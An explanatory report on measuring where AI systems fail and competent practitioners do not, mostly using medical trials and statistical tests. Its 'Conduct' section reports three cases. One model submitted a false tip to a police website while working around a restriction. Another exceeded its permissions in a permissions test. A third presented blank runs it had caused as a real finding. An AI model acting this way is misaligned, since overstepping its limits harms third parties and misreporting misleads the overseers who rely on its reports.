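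Medical Economics suggests that medicine could go the way of chess, where programs playing alone had overtaken the best human-AI teams by 2017. But in chess everyone sees the whole board, while a doctor may know something that the AI doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two hypothetical patients whose measurements are identical at one moment, although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A system that uses only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, but a doctor who saw the patients the day before could tell them apart. A hospital can test how often its doctors have such extra information.

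Inexperience with AI may also explain some of the poor results. In studies where AI alone beat people using the same AI, many participants had never used an advanced generative system, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). Practice might help, though how much is uncertain.

Researchers use the word complementarity for a team that beats both of its members. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as:

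L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI))

L is the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the truth, and min picks the smaller of the two losses. Ferrario and colleagues think this condition is too narrow a goal. Researchers can check it only once they know the right answers, so it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to accept the answer in front of her. A team can also meet it while doing worse for one group of patients or taking far more time on each case. And a team that does worse than the AI alone can still be useful, because it may do much better than doctors do today.

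### A trial in which assistance worked

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI assistance in breast cancer screening on nearly 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and detected 29 per cent more cancers.

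The final results also cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give these figures:

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
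| Cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Newspapers could fairly report that AI-supported screening found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The fall in interval cancers is less certain. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be lower, the same or somewhat higher. The trial did rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which was its aim.

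The MASAI trial provides the kind of evidence a regulator needs to assess an AI assistant, because it compares professionals with and without the system on real patients and follows up the cancers they missed. It probably succeeded partly because a radiologist still read every mammogram and could judge for herself any area the AI marked as suspicious. No patient was assessed by the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists made the AI's results better or worse.

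### Advice that misleads people who would have been right

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, found that AI assistance can also make professionals perform worse. Their experiment, published in 2026, involved 758 consultants and GPT-4, a model from 2023. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it performed up to 40 per cent better than those who didn't. On a task that didn't suit it, according to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, their performance was 19 percentage points lower on average. Some of those who failed that task with the model would probably have succeeded without it.

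Current models are far better than GPT-4, and the particular task may no longer be difficult for them. Users still face the same difficulty, because a wrong answer can look as credible as a right one. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, recommends an introductory period in which employees learn where an AI does well and get feedback on their work. This should help with weaknesses the employer knows about, but it can't teach people to avoid weaknesses nobody has found.

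Clinicians follow bad advice too. In one study, 223 doctors and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct advice from an AI made the odds of a correct decision about ten times higher, but wrong advice made the participants less accurate. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites this study and uses a model to estimate how accurate an AI must be if nurses tend to follow it. The basic formula is:

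error rate = reliance × (1 − A)

A is the AI's accuracy, and reliance is the probability that the nurse follows its advice. In the model, reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a beginner doing a complex task, Tajima's figures give:

reliance = 0.671 + 0.301 × A

If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, the beginner follows it in about 88 per cent of cases, and the error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26 per cent. To keep errors below 10 per cent, the AI needs an accuracy of about 0.89. The requirement is lower for experienced nurses and simpler tasks:

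| Nurse's experience | Simple task | Moderate task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| 2 years | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.891 |
| 10 years | 0.806 | 0.851 | 0.879 |

An AI acting alone would need an accuracy of 0.90 to keep errors below 10 per cent. Putting a beginner in charge of a complex task lowers that requirement by less than one percentage point, because she follows about 94 per cent of the AI's advice. An experienced nurse doing a simple task lowers it much more.

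None of these numbers should become a regulatory standard. The data on reliance come from 3,502 people recruited online, who used an AI to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima chose the effects of experience and difficulty on theoretical grounds, and calls the thresholds illustrative. The basic formula also assumes that a nurse who rejects the AI's advice is always right. Tajima tests a version without that assumption:

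error rate = reliance × (1 − A) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − p)

The new term, p, is the nurse's accuracy when she rejects the advice. If p is 70 per cent for a beginner doing a complex task, the AI needs to be about 91 per cent accurate, which is more than it would need without her.

Even a well-measured threshold would be an average, so an AI could meet it and still have a blind spot.

### Supervisors who no longer do the work

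A supervisor who is good at catching errors may lose that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of cases before they began using AI assistance and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, other researchers dispute that AI caused the drop, and the paper now carries a correction. The result is a reason to watch for loss of skill, but it doesn't prove that AI causes it.

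Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also offers a model of how much work people must do themselves to keep their skills:

h = γ / (φ × π + γ)

In this formula, h is the share of cases that professionals must work through instead of just approving, π is the AI's failure rate, γ is the rate at which skill fades, and φ is the rate at which professionals learn from failures. As the AI becomes more reliable, π falls and h rises towards 1. With Bauer's estimates, radiologists whose AI fails in 10 per cent of cases must work through 92 per cent of all cases, which would use up most of the time the AI saves.

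That figure is probably much too high, because the model assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Radiologists also learn from ordinary cases, and a hospital can train them on old scans with known outcomes, including some the AI got wrong. But the model does describe a real problem. Someone who rarely sees an error gets little practice at spotting one, and this is easy to miss because, while the AI is working well, a supervisor who has lost her skill produces the same results as one who hasn't.

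epocrates reports that ACP considers loss of skill an ethical issue, because patients suffer when an automated system fails and the doctor can no longer catch the mistake. In 2024 ACP had already called for doctors to remain able to make decisions without AI. Regular work without it would help them do so. However, if the AI is better than they are, the patients they treat without it will get worse care. Practising on past cases avoids that cost, though it takes time that the hospital had hoped to save.

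### How good an assistant must be

It is reasonable to demand less of an AI when a professional makes the final decision and can easily check its output. A lawyer can look up a judgment that an AI cites, and a radiologist can examine the area it marks on a scan. But a new nurse may have no way to tell whether an unfamiliar dose is right. If she follows nearly all of the AI's advice, nearly all of its errors reach the patient, so the AI should have to meet almost the same standard as one that acts alone.

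The same reasoning applies to a single blind spot. In the invented clinic, the AI fails in 60 per cent of emergencies and the practitioner in 10 per cent. To bring the AI up to her level, a reviewer must correct at least 83 per cent of those failures without spoiling any correct answers. A specialist who examines the patient might manage that. A doctor who sees only the AI's summary, as may happen when doctors in Utah review renewals, would find it harder. A supervisor can also introduce an error, as a remote assistant did when answering a robotaxi's query about a stopped school bus. A regulator could reasonably allow specialists, but not beginners, to use an AI. Before relying on either group to make the AI safe, the regulator should find out how many of its most dangerous errors that group catches.

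## Where current AI systems fail and average practitioners do not

Under the competent-practitioner standard, the AI errors that matter most are the ones an average practitioner would have avoided. A study can identify these errors only if it shows people succeeding where the AI failed. Many studies report only the AI's failure rate, so readers can't tell whether people would have failed on the same cases. Others include people, but these may be volunteers answering quiz questions or a freelancer whose finished work is used to judge the AI's, and neither is quite an average practitioner.

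The most useful design compares people and machines case by case. *StateSight* (2026) gave thirty adults and two AI models 60 visual problems, then sorted the problems by how many adults and how many models solved them. Problems that at least 80 per cent of the adults solved and neither model did are the kind on which an AI would fail the subset test.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Google team, tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no expertise. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, came first with 97.8 per cent.

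People did worse on the exam, which consists of 136 original questions and three variations on each. Four people answered every original question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and got 90.8 per cent right. That figure overstates their ability, because the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. On the larger initial set, people got 80.3 per cent right. The selection also worked against the models, since a question got into the exam only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed it. The exam is therefore no evidence that the best models are worse than people at simple questions overall.

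The models do less well when they have to be right every time. Each family consists of an original question and three variations, and to pass it a model must answer all four correctly four times each. The five best models passed 86 per cent of families on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 per cent. Nobody tested people this way, but a person who had a 90.8 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and whose errors were independent, would get all four questions in a family right only 68 per cent of the time, even with one try at each. Her errors would probably cluster in the harder families, which would raise that figure, but it might still not reach 86 per cent.

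The few errors that GPT-6.2 Astra still makes seem to come mostly from about 11 of the 544 questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Its score rises only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent when it has four tries at a question instead of one. Across all 18 models, about half of the failures to pass a family came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

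Most of these failures involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of wrong answers to errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. People scored highest on the picture questions, at 84 per cent, and lowest on the mathematical ones, at 76 per cent. The models showed the reverse order, averaging 83 per cent on the pictures and 98 per cent on the mathematical questions. People and models did not answer identical sets of questions, so only the order of their scores is comparable.

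The 86 original questions that all four people solved come closest to a test of blind spots. The models averaged 89 per cent on these, and 81 per cent on the ones about pictures. That average includes some small, cheap models, and the four people would probably have missed at least one question on a second attempt. Still, some kinds of question are plainly easier for people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 picture questions, and argues that researchers should establish what people can solve independently of how models perform. An exam made from models' past failures can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it would come up at work.

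Whether the weakness matters depends on the job. A lawyer reviewing typed contracts never has to count overlapping objects, but a pharmacist may have to count tablets or read a handwritten prescription.

The models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models, which come from three companies, failed the same variation. That variation drew wrong answers in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three questions drew 11 in total. Dividing patients among different systems would limit correlated errors only if the systems had different weaknesses, and in this family they mostly did not.

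### Emergency diagnosis

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024, with two experienced hospital doctors on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each patient's visit, the doctors and the model listed the most likely diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists and usually could not tell which came from the AI. The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

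| Stage of the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model was ahead at every stage. It is now two years old, and both doctors worked at a leading teaching hospital, so a current model would probably have a larger lead over an average doctor.

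These totals don't show whether o1 would pass the subset test. When patients arrived, o1 found the diagnosis in 52 cases and the first doctor in 43. The 27 cases that o1 missed could all be among the doctor's 43 successes, or none of them could. Replacing her with the model would lose 27 correct diagnoses in the first situation and none in the second, but the percentages would be the same in both.

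A second experiment in the paper, which bears more directly on harm, tested o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, on written teaching cases. Graders gave the model full marks for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 occasions, while senior doctors got full marks on 28 and trainee doctors on 16. But in a typical case the model listed 92 per cent of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss, which was not significantly better than the doctors. Only 18 cases had any such diagnoses, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. A regulator worried about emergencies should care more about this second result, although there is less evidence for it.

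Diagnosis is also only part of emergency work. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first and where to send each patient, and they call their experiment a proof of concept.

### When the patient's story is incomplete

In the Boston cases, hospital staff had already questioned the patients and written down the answers. A chatbot that talks to patients has to ask the questions itself, which seems to be harder than working from written answers. The trial that Salisbury described also suggests this, because people using chatbots from 2024 usually failed to reach the right diagnosis. But the trial had no doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would have got the relevant information from them.

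Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, has tested newer models on incomplete information. Its *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models did well at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the facts, but much worse at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the researchers ran 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5, through 29 standard cases between January and December 2025. Medical students graded the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

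According to 2 Minute Medicine, every model failed on more than 80 per cent of differential diagnosis questions, but any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. A model that listed four of five possible conditions would have failed. Practising doctors might not reproduce the manual's full list either.

The two Boston studies can both be right, though they appear to disagree. One found that the model's lead over doctors was greatest when little was known about the patient, and the other found that models struggle at that point. In the emergency cases, o1 scored 14 percentage points lower on arrival than at admission, but the gap for doctors was about 20 points. Early diagnosis is difficult for both doctors and models, so a study without doctors can make a shared difficulty look like a weakness of the AI.

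#### A score that penalises uneven performance

The hospital group also devised a measure, PrIME-LLM, that is meant to expose a model that is strong in some areas and weak in others. It covers differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, treatment and other clinical reasoning. As Peter Attia MD explains, the measure plots the five scores on five axes around a centre, joins them into a polygon and compares its area with that of a perfect polygon. If the axes are evenly spaced, this works out as:

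PrIME-LLM = (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + s₄s₅ + s₅s₁) / 5

Each s is the score in one area, from 0 to 1. The models' results ranged from 0.64 to 0.78.

Under the formula, a model that earned only 0.2 for differential diagnosis could score at most 0.68 overall, even with full marks everywhere else. The best model scored 0.78, which implies that it received substantial partial credit for the lists it failed to complete.

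The penalty for unevenness is smaller than the idea suggests. A model that scores 0.8 in every area gets 0.64 overall, while a model with the same average that scores 1 in four areas and 0 in the fifth gets 0.60. A total inability to choose treatments, for example, would therefore lower the overall score by only 0.04. The order of the axes also matters. A model that scores 0 in two neighbouring areas and 1 in the rest gets 0.40, which is higher than the 0.36 of a model that scores 0.6 throughout. A regulator looking for blind spots would learn more from the five separate scores, with doctors' scores beside them.

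### Paid work

Tests of paid work use longer tasks and a different human baseline. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard in 2.5 per cent of projects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had reached 17.9 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent.

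The best model therefore still falls short of the professional in nearly six projects out of ten. This isn't strong evidence that AI fails where people succeed, because the professional's own work is the standard and so meets it by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief might also produce something worse. To compare an AI with the average practitioner, the researchers would have to hire several freelancers for each project and have judges rate all the results together.

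Employers can use their own standards instead. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the group's requirements for employees. A manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces. Managers also send back people's drafts, so the result doesn't show how often an average researcher would meet the full standard at the first attempt. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard.

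When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. The 2023 chatbot that discussed an impossible potassium level as though the patient really had it also treated a fault in the measurement as a fact about the world. A competent researcher who found a fifth of her results blank would normally check her settings first. GPT-6 Astra's error is a single example, but it comes from one of the strongest models of 2026, working on a task within its field.

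Ethan Mollick, who proposed the best-available-human standard, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or invented facts. He asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after he pointed it out. Mollick admits that he can't always tell a weakness in the AI from a difference in taste or a vague instruction. His claim about simple errors also fits written work better than pictures, which still had many such errors in the Google exam.

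### Conduct

A professional role carries duties as well as tasks, and an AI can breach a duty while carrying out its task. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the police page, it wrote in the form that it might have information about the killing. The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached the police, who first learned of it from Anthropic in October.

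Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. That is a fair description of the outcome, but it depended on a spam filter blocking the tip. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time on it, and a family might have heard that there was news.

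Nobody has measured how often people given the same assignment do this. People do give the police false information, though they usually know that it is wrong. It seems safe to assume that nearly any office worker asked to try out web forms would know not to practise on one for a murder inquiry. One incident can't establish a failure rate, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025. But the incident is a clear example of a failure that an examination would be unlikely to predict, because a model that can explain why false tips are harmful may still send one.

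According to Fortune, Anthropic reported that most of the behaviour was a form of persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Knowing when to stop and ask is an ordinary professional duty, and developers have begun to measure whether models do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement, but it is on OpenAI's own test, and no people took the test for comparison.

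### Why the gaps are uneven

These failures arise partly because developers improve what they can measure. A computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times a day, so models get a lot of practice with reliable feedback on such tasks. There is no reliable automatic test for whether a course on poetry is joyless. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement or for picking up a house style from examples. As Mineault and Griffiths argued, models may also learn some abilities poorly because people rarely write them down.

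Extra reasoning has widened the gap between how well models handle text and how well they handle pictures. Current models can work through a problem step by step before answering, and users can set how much reasoning a model does. When Kelly and colleagues turned the effort down on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of mathematical families that it passed fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent. On picture questions, the share fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent. Reasoning lets a model catch arithmetic errors, but if it has misread the picture, it reasons from the wrong facts.

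Familiar material causes a different kind of error. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers in the Google exam, the model accepted a false premise or answered the original version of a well-known puzzle when the question had changed an important detail. This is a concern for professional work because an unusual case often looks like a common one with a detail changed. People also make this kind of error. When four people were asked about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

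Small error rates add up over long projects. If a project has 20 steps and an AI gets each of them right 98 per cent of the time, it will complete only 67 per cent of such projects without an error. This may help to explain why models that answer nearly every simple question correctly still fail most freelance projects. People answered fewer of the simple questions correctly but do finish such projects, presumably because they are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. The blank results at Epoch and the unnoticed faults in the poetry course suggest that models are weaker at this, though neither was a controlled comparison.

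### Gaps that have closed

Evidence about particular failures goes out of date quickly. Epoch dropped making basic charts from its tests because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. The weakness with pictures is also shrinking. Fable 5.1 passed 50 per cent of the families in the Google exam, and Fable 5.2 passed 74 per cent. On a separate test of reading charts, Anthropic reports 44.8 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 73.4 per cent for Fable 5.2.

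It isn't always clear whether a gap has closed, because the same model can perform very differently depending on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that the higher score came with OpenAI's own software. A regulator therefore has to test the product that clients will use, including its particular software and model version.

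A model's price can matter more than its age. Simple slips with text, such as working out the right answer and then writing down a different one, have nearly disappeared from the best models. In the Google exam, 111 of the 132 failures to carry out simple text procedures came from the smallest models. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, came out in July 2026, only four months before GPT-6.2 Astra. It passed 19 per cent of the families, while Astra passed 92 per cent. A clinic or law firm that buys a service built on a cheap model may still get these failures.

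## How such failures can be found before and after deployment

A regulator can look for an AI's blind spots by testing it and practitioners on the same cases. The testers first list the kinds of case the role involves, drawing on job analyses, past complaints and failures of similar systems. The AI and the practitioners then work separately, and graders who don't know whose answers they are reading mark each one right or wrong. Finally, the testers study the cases that only the practitioners got right. Statisticians call this paired testing, and it gives the case-by-case detail missing from the totals in the Boston emergency study.

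### Comparing answers case by case

Suppose an AI and a practitioner each handle the same 1,000 cases. The figures are invented.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner right | 820 | 30 |
| Practitioner wrong | 110 | 40 |

The AI is right in 93 per cent of cases and the practitioner in 85 per cent. McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain the lead. It ignores the 860 cases in which both were right or both were wrong, because those cases don't separate the two:

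χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (110 − 30)² / (110 + 30) ≈ 45.7

Here b is the number of cases that only the AI got right, and c is the number that only the practitioner got right. If the two were equally good, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. A value of 45.7 leaves no real doubt that the AI is better overall.

The test gives the same value whichever cases make up the 30 that only the practitioner got right, so it can't show whether the AI has a blind spot. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases involve implausible laboratory results. If the 30 were spread evenly, one or two would be in this group, and they might be ordinary variation. But suppose 20 of the 30 are in this group, and the AI alone is right in only 2 of the 50. If both are right in 25 and both are wrong in 3, the practitioner is right in 90 per cent of these cases and the AI in 54 per cent. A split at least as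 uneven as 20 to 2 would occur by chance only about once in 8,000 tries, so the AI has a blind spot here, even though it is far ahead overall.

Testers who search many kinds of case will also find some false alarms. If they compare 50 kinds at the usual 5 per cent significance level, two or three will show a significant difference even if the AI and the practitioner are equally good at everything. So when the AI looks weak on one kind, they should test it again on new cases of that kind.

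The cases that only the AI got right matter too. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI on the mammograms of 454 women in Seoul who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. The AI and the radiologists both caught 205 of the new cancers, the AI alone caught 66, the radiologists alone caught 38, and both missed 145. Overall, the AI caught 59.7 per cent and the radiologists 53.5 per cent, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if the two were equally good at detecting these cancers.

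The AI found about as many cancers as the radiologists in women whose earlier surgery had conserved the breast, and more in women who had had a mastectomy. Of the 38 cancers that only the radiologists caught, 26 were in the first group, but this doesn't show that the AI was weaker there, because it alone caught 27 others in the same group. In total, the AI found 135 cancers in that group and the radiologists found 134. Among women who had had a mastectomy, the AI found 136 and the radiologists found 109.

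### Why a second practitioner is needed

Another practitioner might have lost more than 30 cases. Suppose a colleague works through the same 1,000 cases and fails in 60 that the first practitioner got right. The AI then lost fewer of her successes than he did, so the number 30 is not alarming in itself. The colleague's answers also help to interpret the cluster of 20 implausible results. If he got 18 of those cases right, practitioners in general can probably handle such cases. If he got only 5 right, the first practitioner may be unusually good at them.

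Two trained readers examine each mammogram in the English screening programme, so researchers can measure how often readers disagree. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) studied 401,682 women whose two readers worked independently. Among those who had attended screening before, 5,577 had a cancer diagnosed at that screening, at the next one or in between. Both readers recalled 2,564 of these women for more tests, only the first reader recalled 211, only the second 338, and neither recalled 2,464.

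The second reader therefore missed 7.6 per cent of the cancers that the first reader caught, and the first missed 11.6 per cent of those that the second caught. In Seoul, the AI missed 15.6 per cent of the cancers that the radiologists caught. This suggests that the AI differs from a human reader somewhat more than another human reader would, but the comparison is rough because the Seoul patients had already had cancer and the AI had neither their earlier mammograms nor their clinical records. Having a second radiologist read the Seoul mammograms would have allowed a much better comparison.

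A second human reader can also correct an overestimate of what the AI adds. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 scans from an emergency radiology department for bleeding in the brain. The AI systems flagged 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed, but the second reader found 16 of them, leaving only eight that both readers missed.

### How many cases are enough

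Finding no significant difference between an AI and a practitioner doesn't prove they are equally good, because a small test can miss a large gap. Suppose the practitioner gets 90 of 100 emergencies right and the AI gets 88. She alone gets 8 of them right, and the AI alone gets 6 right. The difference is not significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse for the AI to 5 points better, so the AI might be failing nearly twice as often as she does.

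A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the AI. The regulator chooses in advance the largest shortfall it would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and the AI passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above that limit. With a margin of 5 points, the AI in this example fails. If it were really as good as the practitioner, and they disagreed as often as here, about 440 emergencies would give it an 80 per cent chance of passing. (The margin test discussed earlier demands that the AI be better by some amount, whereas a non-inferiority margin allows it to be slightly worse.)

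Researchers used this method in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, although the second is consistent with the AI finding up to 7 per cent fewer cancers than two radiologists.

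#### Basing the margin on human disagreement

Some work has no answer key and can only be judged against what practitioners say. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a language model with each member of a group of people who label data, for example by rating the quality of a text. The model may replace them if it wins against at least half, after an allowance for its lower cost.

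Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a version that doesn't need the same people to label every item. Their procedure draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and measures whether the panel agrees less than before. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The permitted loss of agreement is:

ε = c × (1 − R)

R is the agreement among the people, where 1 is perfect, and c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the tester accepts. With the recommended c of 0.1, agreement may fall from 0.80 to 0.78 on a clear-cut task, or from 0.40 to 0.34 on a subjective one. Larger panels need a smaller ε because each label then matters less. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35 per cent of the combinations with standard instructions, and in 47 per cent with the best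 instructions for each model.

This sets the tolerance for a subset test in a principled way, since it allows more variation where competent people vary more. As a safety test, though, it will pass a model that repeats a mistake most people make, because the model agrees with them. It can also pass a model that disagrees with a small group, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group that matters.

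#### When no failures appear

A test may find no instances of a rare and serious failure. Statisticians then use the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when n cases produce no failures. The rule works because, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

To show that an AI fails in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, testers need 300 cases without a failure. If they find one failure, they need about 475 cases in all. These numbers apply to each kind of case separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for subgroups of patients in drug trials. A role with 50 kinds of case would therefore require 15,000 cases without a failure. An AI that fails in one case out of 200 is within the 1 per cent limit, but it has only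 a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure.

If emergencies are 1 per cent of a clinic's cases, testers who sample at random must go through about 30,000 cases to collect 300 emergencies. Searching hospital archives for rare kinds of case, or having doctors write realistic examples, takes much less work. The testers must then weight the results by how often each kind really occurs, or rare cases will count for too much in the AI's total score.

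A clean record also depends on how hard anyone looked for failures. When researchers read that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the checks were, how many patients took the drug, and for how long. Doctronic's report of no adverse events covers fewer than 600 completed renewals, so even with perfect checks, the upper bound on the rate of adverse events would be at least one in 200.

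### What practitioners know that the AI doesn't

An AI can be more accurate than doctors while lacking information that they use. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such missing information and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors' decisions about whether to admit these patients were right in 55 per cent of cases, and they admitted 99 per cent of those who turned out to need it. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 on a standard risk score, calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, would have been right in 60 per cent of cases and included 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission.

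The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts and so have the same score. It then swaps the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors had no useful information beyond the nine facts, a swap would be as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse, 2 would have made them better, and the rest would have made no difference. Fewer than one in 1,000 rounds of random swapping produced decisions as good as the doctors' own.

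The doctors therefore knew something that no algorithm could have learned from those nine facts. The test doesn't show what it was, but it may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score. A regulator could use this result to ask for a better system or require a doctor to see the patient. Alur and colleagues warn that their procedure works poorly with many inputs, because few patients are then alike. This would make it hard to use on an AI that reads whole medical records, since two records are rarely identical.

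Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that extra knowledge matters only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a hospital admits anyone whose risk of serious bleeding is above one in six. The score puts a man's risk at 30 per cent, and a doctor who learns that he takes blood thinners raises it to 50. The hospital admits him either way. If she learned something that lowered his risk to 10 per cent, the hospital would send him home, and her knowledge would have made a difference. They measure that difference as:

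value of her knowledge = value of the best action, given what she knows − value of the AI's chosen action, given what she knows

Five radiologists and an AI model read 500 chest X-rays. In the tenth of cases where a radiologist and the model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion would have left the decision unchanged 11 per cent of the time if missed disease and false alarms counted equally. That figure rose to 97 per cent if false alarms counted five times as much as missed disease.

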